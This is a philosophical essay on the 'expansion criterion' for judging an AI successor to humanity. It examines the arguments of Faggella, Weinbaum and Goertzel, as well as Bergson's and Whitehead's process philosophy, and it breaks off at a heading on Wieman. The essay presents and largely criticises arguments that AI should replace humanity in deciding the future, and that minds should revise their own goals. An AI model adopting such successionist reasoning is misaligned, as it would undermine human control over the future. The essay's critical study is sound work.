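# Judging an AI Successor by Its Capacity to Create New Powers and Values

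## What would it mean to judge a successor by its capacity for new values?

AI succession is the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) systems may one day take over humanity's role of deciding how the future goes. A *successor* is a system, or a civilisation of systems, that takes over this role. People might hand the role over on purpose, lose it in a struggle, or drift out of it over a century while living comfortably. Humans need not die out, though some who favour succession accept that they might. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, cite Bales's term for the core of this idea, *disenfranchisement*, which means that AI systems come to play the key role in determining humanity's future.

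Some people look forward to AI replacing humanity. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel described an invitation-only symposium held in New York in September 2025 on the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI that one would gladly prefer to humanity. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. One guest wanted AI to remain a tool, and the organiser, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, warned him that most of the room disagreed. Samuel calls people with such views "AI successionists". The philosopher Émile Torres objects to the label in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), because many people who reject replacement by AI still want posthumans to replace the present species, as long as those posthumans are transformed human beings.

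A related dispute is about "handoverism", planning to let AIs take charge. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, lists the AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak among those who reject handoverism. This dispute is about whether to hand over at all, but even people who would much rather not can ask what would make one successor better than another if one did take over.

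### Theories of value

Answering this question requires a theory of value, an account of which things are good and what makes them so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the basic distinction through a series of questions about why it is good to help people in need. It is good because they get what they need, and that is good, perhaps, because it pleases them. Each answer traces the goodness of one thing to the goodness of another, and the chain has to end at something good for its own sake. Such a thing has *final value*. A thing has *instrumental value* because of what it leads to, as with banknotes, which people generally want only for what they can buy.

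The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who drew this contrast between the two terms in 1983, also allowed that both can apply to a single object. A gorgeously enamelled frying pan may be worth having for its own sake, but only if one can fry with it. Abilities may be like the pan. People normally want an ability for what they can do with it, so anyone who asks for ever more abilities has to explain whether they are good in themselves or good for something.

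"Good" can also mean "good for someone". If John is a villain, his health is good for him, but one might deny that it is a good thing. Samuel's objection to the successionists rests on the related thought that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. A *valuer* is any being that can care about things, or for which things can go well or badly. A successor might be very good for the valuers it creates and terrible for the ones it displaces, and people who talk of "a better successor" often don't say which of these they mean.

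Hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick held that only pleasure has final value. Most philosophers who have written on the question disagree and name several goods. William Frankena's 1973 list, among the longest, includes life, consciousness, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, peace, "adventure and novelty" and a good reputation. Either answer gives a *fixed set of goods*, with one item or thirty, that a successor could be asked to secure.

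One can also accept succession on grounds of kinship, without requiring the successor to achieve anything in particular. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones, and that advanced AIs count as descendants because they inherit human culture.

### The expansion criterion

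A third approach makes demands on the successor but leaves the list of goods open. The notes to an episode of The Trajectory, Faggella's podcast, give the thought in one line as the view of the independent researcher Weaver Weinbaum: intelligence should expand the space of possible goals and values. Turned into a test for successors, it becomes the *expansion criterion*:

> A successor is acceptable only if it keeps widening the range of powers, experiences and values that can exist.

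"Only if" makes this a necessary condition. A successor that fails it is unacceptable, but one that passes may still be unacceptable on other grounds, for instance because the new experiences are new kinds of agony. "Keeps" rules out a successor that invents a lot at first and then stops. "Range" refers to kinds, so a trillion copies of one contented mind add no more range than the original did.

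"Can exist" is harder to interpret. The *possibility space* is everything that could be done, experienced or valued from a given state of the world. If "could" carries no time limit, this space never grows, because whatever people manage in the year 3000 by steps that begin today is already possible today. More generally, let R(s) be everything reachable from state s, however long the route. When the world moves from s to a later state s′, everything in R(s′) was already in R(s), because it could be reached from s through s′. Each move therefore leaves the space unchanged or shrinks it. On this reading, no successor could ever meet the criterion, and the best any could do is lose as little of the space as possible.

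Widening the range of possibilities makes sense only if there is a limit on how they can be reached, such as within the next ten years. That range can grow. A human heart transplant was not achievable within ten years in 1900, but it was in 1960, since surgeons performed the first one in 1967. Growth usually brings losses too. A dam brings electric light but floods a valley, ending the way of life there. Widening therefore has to mean that the gains exceed the losses, because almost nothing would qualify if it meant gaining possibilities without losing any. Comparing gains and losses requires some way to count or weigh possibilities, which the criterion currently lacks.

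### Powers, experiences and values

The criterion also combines three things that can grow separately: what can be done (powers), what can be felt (experiences) and what can be cared about (values).

Samuel mentions two technologies that illustrate the first gap: brain chips that enable mind-reading and magnetic implants that give the wearer a sixth sense. Mind-reading is mainly a new power, while the implant mainly adds a feeling, since a compass would find north just as well. In a more extreme case, unconscious machines might go on gaining abilities for a million years, moving planets and redesigning genomes, without feeling anything. Or a colony of paralysed dreamers might have sensations that no creature has had before, without ever doing anything.

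Values can widen while powers and experiences stay the same. A growing number of people hold that untouched wilderness is good for its own sake, though Frankena's long list leaves it out. Nobody needed a new organ or machine to begin caring about it. Whether wilderness had that value all along is a separate and much older dispute. New values also make new losses possible, since only someone who has come to love a forest can grieve when it burns.

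Values can narrow while powers grow. A successor with a single unchanging aim might need enormous new technology to pursue it, and might treat every competing aim as an obstacle. It therefore matters whether the "and" in the criterion requires a successor to widen all three ranges or just any one of them. The unconscious machines fail under the strict reading but pass under the weaker one, as would a tyrant who develops new technology. The strict reading is more plausible, because the weaker one would accept a universe with no valuers in it.

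### Why the worry about lock-in makes it attractive

*Lock-in* is a state in which one set of values or institutions controls the future and nobody can change it. No human regime has achieved this so far, partly because rulers die, money runs out and children disagree with their parents. An AI successor might copy itself exactly, never age and face no rivals, in which case its original aims could last as long as it did.

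A fixed set of goods, however carefully drawn up, preserves whatever its makers got wrong. If the handover had taken place in a century when educated opinion accepted slavery, a successor that faithfully secured that century's goods would still be preserving that mistake. Few people would now claim that ours is the first age without a comparable one. The pragmatist philosopher John Dewey went further and thought any timeless list misconceived, because solving one problem creates the next, and an end in one setting is a means in another.

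Chin and colleagues raise a similar concern in their study of control. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, an agent must also be able to *re-set* its goals, and being unable to do so is one way it can lose control. They are writing about how humans might stay in control, and do not propose the expansion criterion. But if we apply their definition to whole civilisations, a civilisation that achieves all its goals for ever but cannot revise them has lost part of its control over its future, however satisfied its members are.

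The expansion criterion appeals to people who worry about lock-in because it names no goods, and so leaves less room for the founding generation's errors. But meeting the criterion is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding lock-in. A successor could host ten thousand new systems of value in well-kept reservations and still lock in the future, because its own aims, which nobody can revise, would govern everything outside them. Conversely, a free people could avoid lock-in by keeping every institution open to amendment, yet fail the criterion because they choose, generation after generation, a quiet life with few novelties.

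A successor permanently committed to expansion also has one value locked in already, which is expansion itself. Not all lock-in is bad, and many people who fear it would welcome a permanent ban on torture. Some of them want only *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open while one may still learn which option is best, and would gladly let expansion stop once they had learned it.

### Three candidate successors

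Three imaginary successors show how the criterion works. Each governs the whole reachable universe and has the same matter and energy to work with.

The **happiness successor** identifies the best kind of happiness now known, fills every galaxy it can reach with minds enjoying it, and then changes nothing more.

The **inventive successor** keeps producing new kinds of mind, art and aim, many of which would baffle anyone alive today. *The Space Of Possible Minds*, an essay in Noema, predicts a similar change on a smaller scale, in which the coming diversity of beings will overturn old ideas of what humans should value.

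The **shuffling successor** produces endless trivial variants. It composes symphonies that differ in one note, and it breeds creatures that each care only about one number, 4,017 for one and 4,018 for the next.

| Candidate | Powers | Experiences | Values | Apparent ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness successor | Grow until the work is done, then stop | Stay at the best kind already known | Stay fixed | Fails |
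| Inventive successor | Keep widening | Keep widening | Keep widening | Passes |
| Shuffling successor | Depends on what counts as a new power | Depends on what counts as a new experience | Depends on what counts as a new value | Unclear |

The happiness successor fails the expansion criterion, even though it would probably need astonishing feats of engineering to reach its goal. Many people will also reject it. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought it absurd to prefer a world of pure pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure that also held knowledge, love, the enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities. But a longer list of goods would answer Moore's complaint. A successor that secured every good Frankena named would satisfy him, yet it would still fail the criterion if it never let a new kind of good appear. Frankena's list includes "adventure and novelty", but the successor's subjects could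 have fresh adventures every day for a billion years without anyone coming to care about a new sort of thing. This richer successor is the more serious rival. A convinced hedonist will reply that if only happiness matters, the happiness successor is the best possible outcome and the criterion is wrong to reject it. A defender of expansion then has to claim either that variety has final value or that nobody is yet entitled to the hedonist's confidence.

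The inventive successor passes, and it is clearly the kind the criterion's supporters have in mind. But it passes whether or not its new arts are any good.

The shuffling successor causes the most trouble for this test. If we count its products one by one, they endlessly widen the range of what exists. A defender of the test might reply that the successor brings nothing new within reach, since a machine that can breed a devotee of 4,017 can already breed a devotee of 4,018. That reply works for small numbers, but it fails if the successor keeps enlarging its memory and breeds creatures devoted to numbers longer than any it could have stored ten years before. Each decade then brings new passions within reach, so the shuffling successor passes the ten-year version of the test too, though hardly anyone would call it worthy.

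It lacks *significant* difference, but significance depends on who is judging. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, consider open-endedness, roughly the property of a process that keeps producing new and significant things, with respect to a human observer. Yet a human observer is badly placed to judge these successors. Just as a dog sees only people pushing bits of wood about in both chess and draughts, humans might see the inventive successor's later works as an endless stream of things with no visible point, much like the output of the shuffling one. The creature devoted to 4,017, meanwhile, may find its neighbour's passion quite alien. Telling the two successors apart therefore requires a judgement about which differences matter, which is a value judgement of the kind that an open list seemed to make unnecessary.

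## What do its present advocates ask of a successor?

Anyone who asks for an expanding successor must judge which differences matter, and current advocates do so in different ways. Daniel Faggella has done the most to publicise the idea, through his podcast The Trajectory and two symposia in 2025.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella was already discussing worthy successors in 2024, in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI*. The topic came up right after the question of whether humanity should eventually create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all kinds of mental work.

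The first symposium took place in San Francisco. Wired reported on it in June 2025, in an article that the Center for Genetics and Society has excerpted. AI researchers, philosophers and technologists met on a Sunday afternoon in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. Faggella's theme was that the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that people "would gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life". The New York symposium followed in September. Samuel reported for Vox that Faggella told the guests it would be silly to try to preserve the human species as it is, and warned against tying "all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". AI company staff attended, but because guests came by invitation, their attendance is weak evidence of opinion in the field. It is no evidence of their employers' plans.

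Others also welcome AI successors, including the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who sees succession as a stage in the universe's evolution, and the effective accelerationists, who want technology to grow as fast as possible. Unlike them, Faggella welcomes only worthy successors.

Samuel explains worthiness by comparing humanity to a torch that currently carries the flame of consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value. He says this flame may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is perhaps not the best torch for it. An AI might carry it much further, and generate bliss and kinds of experience that humans will never have.

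His other central idea is *potentia*, the whole set of powers a living thing has to persist, act and experience. The word comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who, as the scholarly entry *Power* explains, typically used it for causal efficacy or the power of acting and used *potestas* for political power. Faggella pairs the two words in the title of an essay on governing AGI, which he lists in the notes to his podcast episode *Planetary Computation and the Future of Life*. The title also mentions a "Goldilocks zone", which suggests that he wants enough authority over AGI to keep it on a good course but not so much that it stops the growth of new powers.

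Spinoza's own account of *potentia* fits this argument poorly, however. He thought that every thing strives to persist in its own being, and that its power grows or shrinks relative to its own nature. In the *Ethics* he says that a horse is destroyed as much by turning into a man as by turning into an insect. On that view, replacing humans with something more powerful would not increase human *potentia*. Faggella needs to appeal instead to the total or the highest *potentia* in the world, whoever has it.

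Summaries of Faggella's proposal usually list two traits that a worthy successor must have. It must be conscious, and it must share life's drive to keep expanding itself, for which he borrows the term *autopoiesis*. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word for the way a living cell keeps producing its own parts. A cell can do this for years without becoming anything new, so Faggella is asking for more than their term covers.

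Requiring consciousness rules out machines that move planets for a million years and feel nothing, and requiring self-expansion rules out a conscious successor that stops expanding. Without these traits, Faggella's definition would not imply the expansion criterion, since a convinced hedonist would gladly prefer the happiness successor. Koetsier's *After AGI with Dan Faggella* lists post-human bliss through advanced simulations among the subjects of their conversation. If bliss were all that mattered, there would be no reason to ask for new powers once the simulations worked. Faggella's position therefore makes sense only if bliss is one good among many, most of them still unknown.

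His case for succession then looks like this:

1. The flame is what matters most, and its carriers matter mainly because they carry it.
2. As living things have gained powers, they have come to enjoy higher goods. Humans enjoy goods that no horseshoe crab can.
3. AGI could have powers as far beyond ours as ours are beyond the crab's.
4. If it were conscious, it would therefore enjoy goods higher than any of ours.
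5. Whoever can enjoy the highest goods should determine the future of life.
6. So we should gladly prefer such an AGI, rather than humanity, to determine it.

Many people will reject the first premise because they value particular people, not just the experience those people contain. Parents, for example, would not exchange their child for a better carrier of consciousness. But even someone who accepts the premise has no reason yet to choose a single carrier, since a new one need not replace the old. Whether humanity is the *best* carrier matters only if the carriers compete for matter and energy or for the right to decide.

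The fifth premise, which moves from enjoying goods to ruling, is weaker still. Getting more from music than anyone else in town does not make someone the right person to be mayor. Ruling well also depends on how the ruler treats everyone else, which the ability to enjoy high goods does not guarantee. Faggella could reply that whoever rules decides whether the higher goods ever come to exist, and that a cautious humanity might forbid them. That is a fair point against a humanity that forbids everything. It supports leaving room for new kinds of mind, which is possible without putting them in charge.

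### Does the horseshoe crab support the inference?

Premises 2 to 4 form an argument by analogy, which gives the proposal most of its appeal. Few people think the universe would be as good if life had stopped at horseshoe crabs. They eat worms and clams, spawn on beaches and, as far as anyone can tell, have no music, mathematics or friendship. If something had decided 400 million years ago that they were enough, and had stopped evolution there, those three things would not exist. We may be in the same position now, with goods still to come that would be lost if development stopped with us.

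The analogy depends on the claim that our goods are *higher* than the crab's, and we are the ones making that claim. *Evolutionary Success* (2023) points out that talk of evolutionary "success" or "progress" puts a positive spin on certain trends, and that values are present however carefully one tries to keep them out. Judged by survival, crabs rank far above us, since animals of their kind go back about 445 million years and our species about 300,000. To rank humans higher, one has to care about something other than survival, such as understanding or love. Most people do, and they may be right to, but then the ranking comes from our values rather than the fossil record.

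In 1861, John Stuart Mill proposed ranking two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. Nobody has been both a person and a horseshoe crab, so nobody is qualified to compare their pleasures. An AGI might one day be able to compare its own pleasures with ours, if it could run a faithful copy of a human mind within itself. Its report would be better evidence than anything we could say about crabs, but we would have to trust it even though it would be asking to succeed us.

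Another weakness is that a single comparison between crabs and humans, chosen by humans, does not establish a trend. Tapeworms descend from free-living worms that had guts, and they have lost theirs while flourishing biologically. Evolution also produces new powers that bring nothing higher with them. The same work describes an imagined species that survives and expands by using resources wastefully and destroying its competition, leaving its environment depleted and less diverse, and suggests we would not be happy to call this success. A successor might well be like that species, with far more power than we have and nothing we would recognise as a higher good.

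The analogy also works only if the capacity for goods grows with the power to act. This may be roughly true of animals, since the brain that plans a hunt also enjoys the meal. But a machine could outdo every mathematician and feel nothing when it finds a proof, in which case mathematics would contain no good for it, even if the proof is beautiful. Some human goods also don't come from intelligence. Friendship comes in large part from long childhoods and the need for help, and an AGI that never needed anyone might have no use for it. So we would have to assume separately that the AGI is conscious, and we would also need some reason to expect a conscious AGI to have goods better than ours and not merely stranger.

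The crab's own interests raise another problem. Humans have higher goods, if anyone does, yet people catch horseshoe crabs for fishing bait and bleed them to test medicines for bacterial toxins. A crab able to vote on the rise of humans would have had little reason to vote for it gladly. A defender of Faggella will rightly reply that people, unlike crabs, can care about goods they will never enjoy. People plant oaks and leave money to grandchildren whose tastes they don't share. But they usually do so for someone they care about or for goods they partly understand. Faggella asks for the same generosity towards an unrelated stranger whose goods, by his own account, we can't grasp.

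By the same argument, if humans should step aside for AGI, then AGI should step aside for whatever exceeds it by as much as it exceeds humans, and so on for as long as anything better is possible. No successor would therefore be worthy of ruling for good. Faggella may welcome this, since he wants the process of life to keep expanding.

Despite these objections, we still have good reason not to treat any present list of goods as complete. Our inability to imagine some good is no evidence that it doesn't exist, just as a crab's inability to imagine music is no evidence that music is worthless. But we can't infer from this how likely higher goods are, or that AGI would be the one to reach them. Humans might reach them by changing themselves, and Faggella's description of his podcast mentions "man-machine merger" alongside AGI.

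### Weinbaum and Veitas on where goals come from

David Weinbaum, known as Weaver, started from a question about intelligence rather than succession. He founded NuNet and developed the theory of *open-ended intelligence* with the researcher Viktoras Veitas. He appeared in The Trajectory's "Worthy Successor" series, where Faggella, in *Designing Intelligence for Freedom and Care*, introduced Weinbaum's view that intelligence should do more than optimise for predefined goals.

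Most AI research assumes that somebody has already set the goal, such as winning at chess or delivering a parcel. Even very general theories do this. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to maximise any computable reward in any computable environment, which takes the agent, the reward and the environment as given. Weinbaum and Veitas ask how an agent with goals comes to exist, a process they call *individuation*. A newborn doesn't want to play the cello or be a good neighbour. Over twenty years, a person who wants these things takes shape, and the wants develop along with the person. On this view, solving problems is a late and fairly narrow part of intelligence, which consists mostly of forming the agents who have the problems.

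One can reconstruct the step from there to a demand on successors like this:

1. Skill at reaching goals presupposes an agent that has goals.
2. Individuation produces such agents, and their goals with them.
3. Individuation is therefore more basic to intelligence than skill at reaching goals.
4. A system confined to the goals its makers gave it has the skill but does not continue the process.
5. So a fully intelligent system would go on forming new goals and values, and would expand the space of possible ones.
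6. Intelligence ought to be like that.

The first two premises are plausible, and they hold for every known agent with goals of its own. The third is harder to assess, because "basic" can mean that something comes first or that it matters more. Digestion comes before poetry, but that does not make it a higher achievement. A critic could also accept everything up to the fifth step as an account of what "intelligence" should mean. A brilliant system with one fixed goal would then be less intelligent than we thought, but it would not be defective, just as a chess program is not defective for playing only chess.

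The final step therefore needs a value that the theory of individuation does not contain. The origin of our goals explains why we have them, but it gives us no reason to want more of them. History has produced plenty of new aims that nobody should be glad of, including new reasons to persecute neighbours, and each of these widened the space of possible values. Weinbaum might answer that nobody has to act on every value in a wider space, and that minds with more to choose from can choose better. That would make expansion valuable as a means, but it would also require a standard for choosing well, which expansion can't provide by itself. Care, which the episode's title mentions alongside freedom, seems to be such a standard, and a successor could expand the space of values without caring about anyone.

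### Goertzel on keeping a self and outgrowing it

In *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel ranks Weinbaum's theory among the more interesting ideas about general intelligence, then works out what would motivate such a mind. He uses "individuation" more narrowly than Weinbaum and Veitas, to mean a system's survival as a robust and distinct individual under uncertain conditions and with limited resources. He balances this against *self-transcendence*, which means becoming something the system's earlier versions could not have understood.

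Goertzel starts by criticizing expected reward, the standard way for AI agents to choose actions. The agent estimates how good each outcome would be, weights it by its probability and adds the results into a single number. Suppose a composer is thinking of giving up everything she knows about harmony, with an even chance of a triumph worth +10 and a disaster worth −10. The expected reward is 0, the same as if she changed nothing. Goertzel would keep the two scenarios separate, because thinking about both might lead her to redefine the action, or even what counts as a triumph. He accepts reward calculations as tools that a mind adjusts to its context. In OpenCog, his design for an AGI, the system can represent its own reward function as one more piece of knowledge and revise it.

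He proposes two goals for the top level of such a mind. The goal he labels G0 is to maintain individuation and also to self-transcend, growing into something broader that encompasses one's present being. G1 is to enable G0 for all systems. His case for them amounts to this:

1. A mind whose goals are fixed and separate from the rest of it cannot grow in any fundamental way.
2. A mind that only preserves itself gets stuck.
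3. A mind that only transforms itself dissolves, and then nothing is left to grow.
4. So an open-ended mind must pursue both self-preservation and self-transformation, even though they conflict.
5. Other minds have the same two needs, and minds do best together when they support each other in meeting them.
6. So an open-ended mind should help all systems to persist and to outgrow themselves.

Because the two halves of G0 conflict, Goertzel turns to *paraconsistent logic*. In ordinary logic, a contradiction proves every statement. From "it is raining" we can infer "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese". If we add "it is not raining", we can infer that the moon is made of cheese. Paraconsistent logics block such inferences, so a mind can hold a contradiction without having to accept every statement. Goertzel suggests that for anyone who is really growing, "future me is the same as past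 me" is both true and false.

The conflict probably doesn't need a special logic. A person can be the same as her younger self in some respects and different in others without contradiction. Goertzel himself turns the paradox into a sequence over time, in which a strong individual has the resources for a radical transformation, may be weakened by it, and then becomes strong again. Ordinary logic can describe this sequence. There is still a trade-off between stability and change, but his proposal does not depend on the logic he prefers.

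The jump to G1 is more serious, since a mind could want its own growth and care nothing for anyone else's. Goertzel remarks that his post presents some conclusions without adequate attention to the arguments for them, and this seems to be one of them. He describes healthy cooperation as each agent trying to keep every individual and the group in a state where none can do better without another doing worse, but this describes agents who already cooperate. He also suggests that if the universe tends towards G1, this tendency would act like an immune system against runaway minds, but the post offers no evidence for the tendency.

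Goertzel is more specific than Faggella or Weinbaum about how minds fail. In *attachment*, a system keeps repeating close variations on some small pattern even when this blocks larger and more interesting ones. In *dissolution*, it abandons its characteristic patterns and merges into something bigger. He blames attachment partly on learning from punishment, because a system that may lose what it has will cling to it, and he thinks learning from positive rewards causes much less of it. This might hold for minds with human-like fears. But for a standard reinforcement learner that runs without end and discounts future rewards, adding the same amount to every reward, even enough to make every penalty positive, leaves the best course of action unchanged.

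A third failure is the *paperclip maximiser*, a hypothetical AGI whose only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. Goertzel argues that no open-ended intelligence would pursue this goal, because success would destroy the system. He concedes that a paperclip maximiser may be possible, but would class it as a rogue physical process, like an atom bomb, and not as a general intelligence. Classifying it this way would not make it less dangerous to people.

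### What each would count as failure

| | What should expand | What counts as failure | Does the successor have to be conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faggella | The powers of life, and the goods they bring within reach | The flame goes out, or life stops expanding | Yes |
| Weinbaum | The space of possible goals and values | Intelligence only optimises for goals set in advance | Not an explicit condition |
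| Goertzel | The ability of every system to persist and outgrow itself | Attachment, dissolution, or a closed goal such as paperclips | Not an explicit condition, though he values joy |

All three would reject the happiness successor, which finds one good state and repeats it. For Goertzel it would be a plain case of attachment. His idea of attachment also counts against the shuffling successor, whose creatures each love a different number. These creatures are close variations on a small pattern, so the successor is stuck no matter how many it makes. But how close they are depends on a measure of similarity, which on Goertzel's account depends on the observer. In his rough formal sketch, an observer picks out a chain of systems, each continuing the one before, and rates the chain's intelligence by the complexity of its environment and of its dealings with that environment. Feeling isn't part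 of the rating, so an unconscious chain could score as well as a conscious one.

The proposals differ more sharply on the place of existing people. In Faggella's proposal, humans matter as carriers of the flame, and a better carrier could take over from them. Torres, among others, calls outlooks of this kind pro-extinctionist. Under Goertzel's G1, humans are among the systems that a successor must help to persist and grow, so it could not simply push them aside. This protection is limited because "all systems" includes many besides humans, and a successor would have to choose between them when resources are short. Goertzel also allows that a society of fairly autonomous agents might become a single collective mind in an open-ended way. The open-endedness of the process would do little to reassure someone who dreads that outcome.

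Faggella and Goertzel also implicitly disagree about whether anyone could pick a worthy successor. To gladly prefer an AGI, a person needs some idea of what it will do. Goertzel holds that one can often see in hindsight which goals an open-ended mind was pursuing, but that predicting its goals after its next transformation is generally impossible or infeasible. He describes chains of systems, each creating the next with only a crude understanding of what it will be like, and humans building AGI would be one link in such a chain. If he is right, the more open-ended a successor is, the less we can know about what we are agreeing to. People could still judge its starting character or insist on limits that it must keep through every change, but those limits would close off part of what it could become.

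## Why did process philosophers make creativity the highest principle?

Goertzel's chains of minds, each creating a next one that it only crudely understands, resemble the older picture of the universe in process philosophy. *Process philosophy* is the view that reality fundamentally consists of events, and that lasting things such as stones and people are patterns in those events. Several process philosophers treated the making of new things as the most basic fact. The American theologian Henry Nelson Wieman also held that it deserves more devotion than anything it produces, which makes his view the closest ancestor of the expansion criterion. A principle can be "highest" because it applies to everything or because nothing is better, and it matters a lot which of these a writer has shown.

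### Bergson and the open future

The French philosopher Henri Bergson, in *Creative Evolution* (1907), started from the experience of time. To drink a glass of sugared water, a person has to wait for the sugar to dissolve. Bergson thought that physics leaves out this waiting, because its equations would hold just as well if the whole history of the universe were laid out at once. He called lived time *duration*. In duration the past accumulates in the present, like snow on a rolling snowball, so no moment can repeat an earlier one. Hearing a song for the second time, for example, differs from hearing it for the first because the listener has already heard it.

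Bergson then applied this idea to life. Mechanists held that the arrangement of matter at the start fixed every later species, while finalists held that life carries out a plan. Bergson objected that if either view were true, time would add nothing. He proposed an *élan vital*, or vital impetus, that passes from generation to generation and splits into diverging lines as it meets resistance, like a shell bursting into fragments that burst again. The biologist Julian Huxley joked that this explained life no better than an *élan locomotif* would explain a railway engine. Bergson's main evidence was the eye. Scallops and humans both have eyes with a lens and a retina, and he doubted that chance variations could have produced such an intricate organ twice. Biologists now have a better explanation, since natural selection keeps each slight improvement in sight wherever it occurs.

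Bergson's idea of an open future doesn't depend on the vital impetus. In a later essay, *The Possible and the Real* (1930), he argued that people are wrong to picture possibilities as a stock of ready-made options. Nobody could have described *Hamlet* in full before Shakespeare wrote it, because describing it in full would have meant writing it. We can say that it had been possible only after it was written. If he is right, we can no longer argue that a possibility space without a time limit never grows, since that argument assumed a complete set of everything reachable from each state. A critic can reply that a set may be complete even though nobody can list it. An undetermined future isn't enough to answer the critic, since nobody knows how a die will fall and yet it has exactly six faces. Bergson needs the stronger claim that some options don't exist until somebody makes them.

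### How many things become one

In *Process & Reality* (1929), Alfred North Whitehead, an English mathematician who turned to metaphysics late in life, extended creation to everything, living or not. The basic units of his world are *actual occasions*, very brief events that he called "drops of experience". A stone or a person is a long series of them, and even a puff of existence in distant empty space counts as one. He held that anything real must have some experience, though the experience need not be conscious.

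Take a listener at the moment she hears the fourth note of a tune. Much simplified, Whitehead's account of that moment goes like this:

1. The new occasion begins with many finished ones, such as the moments in which she heard the first three notes and the latest events in her ear. It takes account of each of them in a particular way, with pleasure or unease, for instance. Whitehead calls this taking-account a *prehension*.
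2. It also prehends *eternal objects*, which are pure forms such as a colour or a musical interval. Some of them were absent from the moments just before, and they offer ways in which this moment could differ.
3. It excludes a good deal. The hum of the refrigerator may contribute nothing to what she hears.
4. An aim at one unified feeling guides the way in which the rest grow together, a process that Whitehead calls *concrescence*.
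5. The process ends in a single, fully definite feeling, the *satisfaction*. She hears the fourth note as the turn of this particular tune.
6. The occasion then perishes as a subject, but it remains as a fact that later occasions must take into account.

When an occasion finishes, it joins the *n* finished occasions in its world, so its successors start from *n* + 1. In Whitehead's words, "The many become one, and are increased by one." No two occasions start from exactly the same data, so none can exactly repeat another.

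*Creativity* is Whitehead's name for the general fact that this keeps happening. Together with the notions of "one" and "many", it forms the *Category of the Ultimate*, which every other idea in his system presupposes. He gave it the place Aristotle had given to substance, the thing that stays the same while its qualities change. Whitehead thought that every philosophy has something ultimate that is actual only in its instances. For Spinoza, from whom Faggella takes *potentia*, this was God, and particular things were God's modes. Whitehead kept this arrangement but denied that the ultimate is any more real than its instances, so there is no creativity without particular occasions.

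Whitehead's system limits what can be new. New occasions keep arising, but he states that there are no new eternal objects, so the stock of pure possibilities never grows. *Real potentiality*, meaning the forms available to an occasion given everything that has happened before it, can change. In this respect he is further from Bergson than from the version of the expansion criterion that measures what people can reach within a limited time.

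### Does evil share in creativity?

Creativity in this sense is everywhere. Whitehead says the Castle Rock in Edinburgh lasts because of the decisions made along its own series of occasions. A dull minute in its history is as much an instance of creativity as the writing of *Hamlet*. The happiness successor, repeating one blissful state for ever, would be as much an instance of it as the inventive successor, so nobody could use creativity to choose between them.

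Whitehead did not treat creativity as a standard of value. An online *Contextual Index* collects 39 passages on creativity from *Process and Reality*. In one, he writes that creativity, like Aristotle's matter, is "without a character of its own", much as the same bronze can become a statue or a cannon. In another passage, he argues that events are always particular, using the example that *that* wolf ate *that* lamb, and both of them knew it. Creativity, the process by which many things become one, is present in the lamb's terror just as it is in a listener's pleasure.

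Scholars disagree about what creativity is. According to the Whitehead Encyclopedia's *The Mystery of Creativity*, A. H. Johnson took it to be a universal that every occasion illustrates, while William Christian thought it an everyday notion that Whitehead could in principle have done without. The article defends a more active reading, citing Whitehead's later *Adventures of Ideas* (1933), where creativity drives the world. Lowe, in *Whitehead's Metaphysical System*, likewise describes a drive towards endless new syntheses. Even on this reading, which sounds more like praise, creativity can drive the world towards bad things as well as good ones.

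Whitehead's account of value depends on *intensity* and *beauty*. Every occasion aims at intensity of feeling, both in itself and in the future that matters to it. Intensity increases when an experience holds differences together as contrasts, as a chord does with its notes. In *Adventures of Ideas*, he uses *beauty* to mean the way the parts of an experience suit one another. An experience can fail by being trivial, with too little contrast, or discordant, with parts that obstruct one another. For him, evil consists largely of this obstruction. He also finds a deeper evil in the mere passage of time, because each new moment pushes earlier ones out of living experience.

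In Whitehead's system, novelty is a means. God supplies the aim with which each occasion begins, and order and novelty are "but the instruments" of God's own aim at intensity. Whitehead even writes that God is "indifferent alike to preservation and to novelty". He did think civilisations need fresh ideas. Europe, he says, covered itself with Gothic buildings and then grew so tired of them that it seemed to lose all feeling for their beauty. But he also thought that losing the past weakens the present as much as being dominated by the past does.

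His standards handle the shuffling successor better than the bare expansion criterion does. A creature that cares only about the number 4,017 has hardly any contrast in its experience, so a trillion creatures like it would live trivial lives, however novel each one was. The happiness successor is harder for him to reject. He could say its one state would go stale, but a successor able to redesign minds could presumably remove boredom. He would then have to show that an unchanging happiness is shallower than the alternatives, which is a claim about the quality of experience rather than the number of kinds.

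Whitehead's premises imply that creativity always brings some value with it, because every occasion has value for itself. But a moment of torture is also an occasion, so this doesn't show that creativity itself is good. Whitehead says that the aim an occasion receives is the best for its situation, but that the best may be bad. In such cases he compares God to Ate, the Greek goddess of mischief.

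### Wieman's devotion to the source of good

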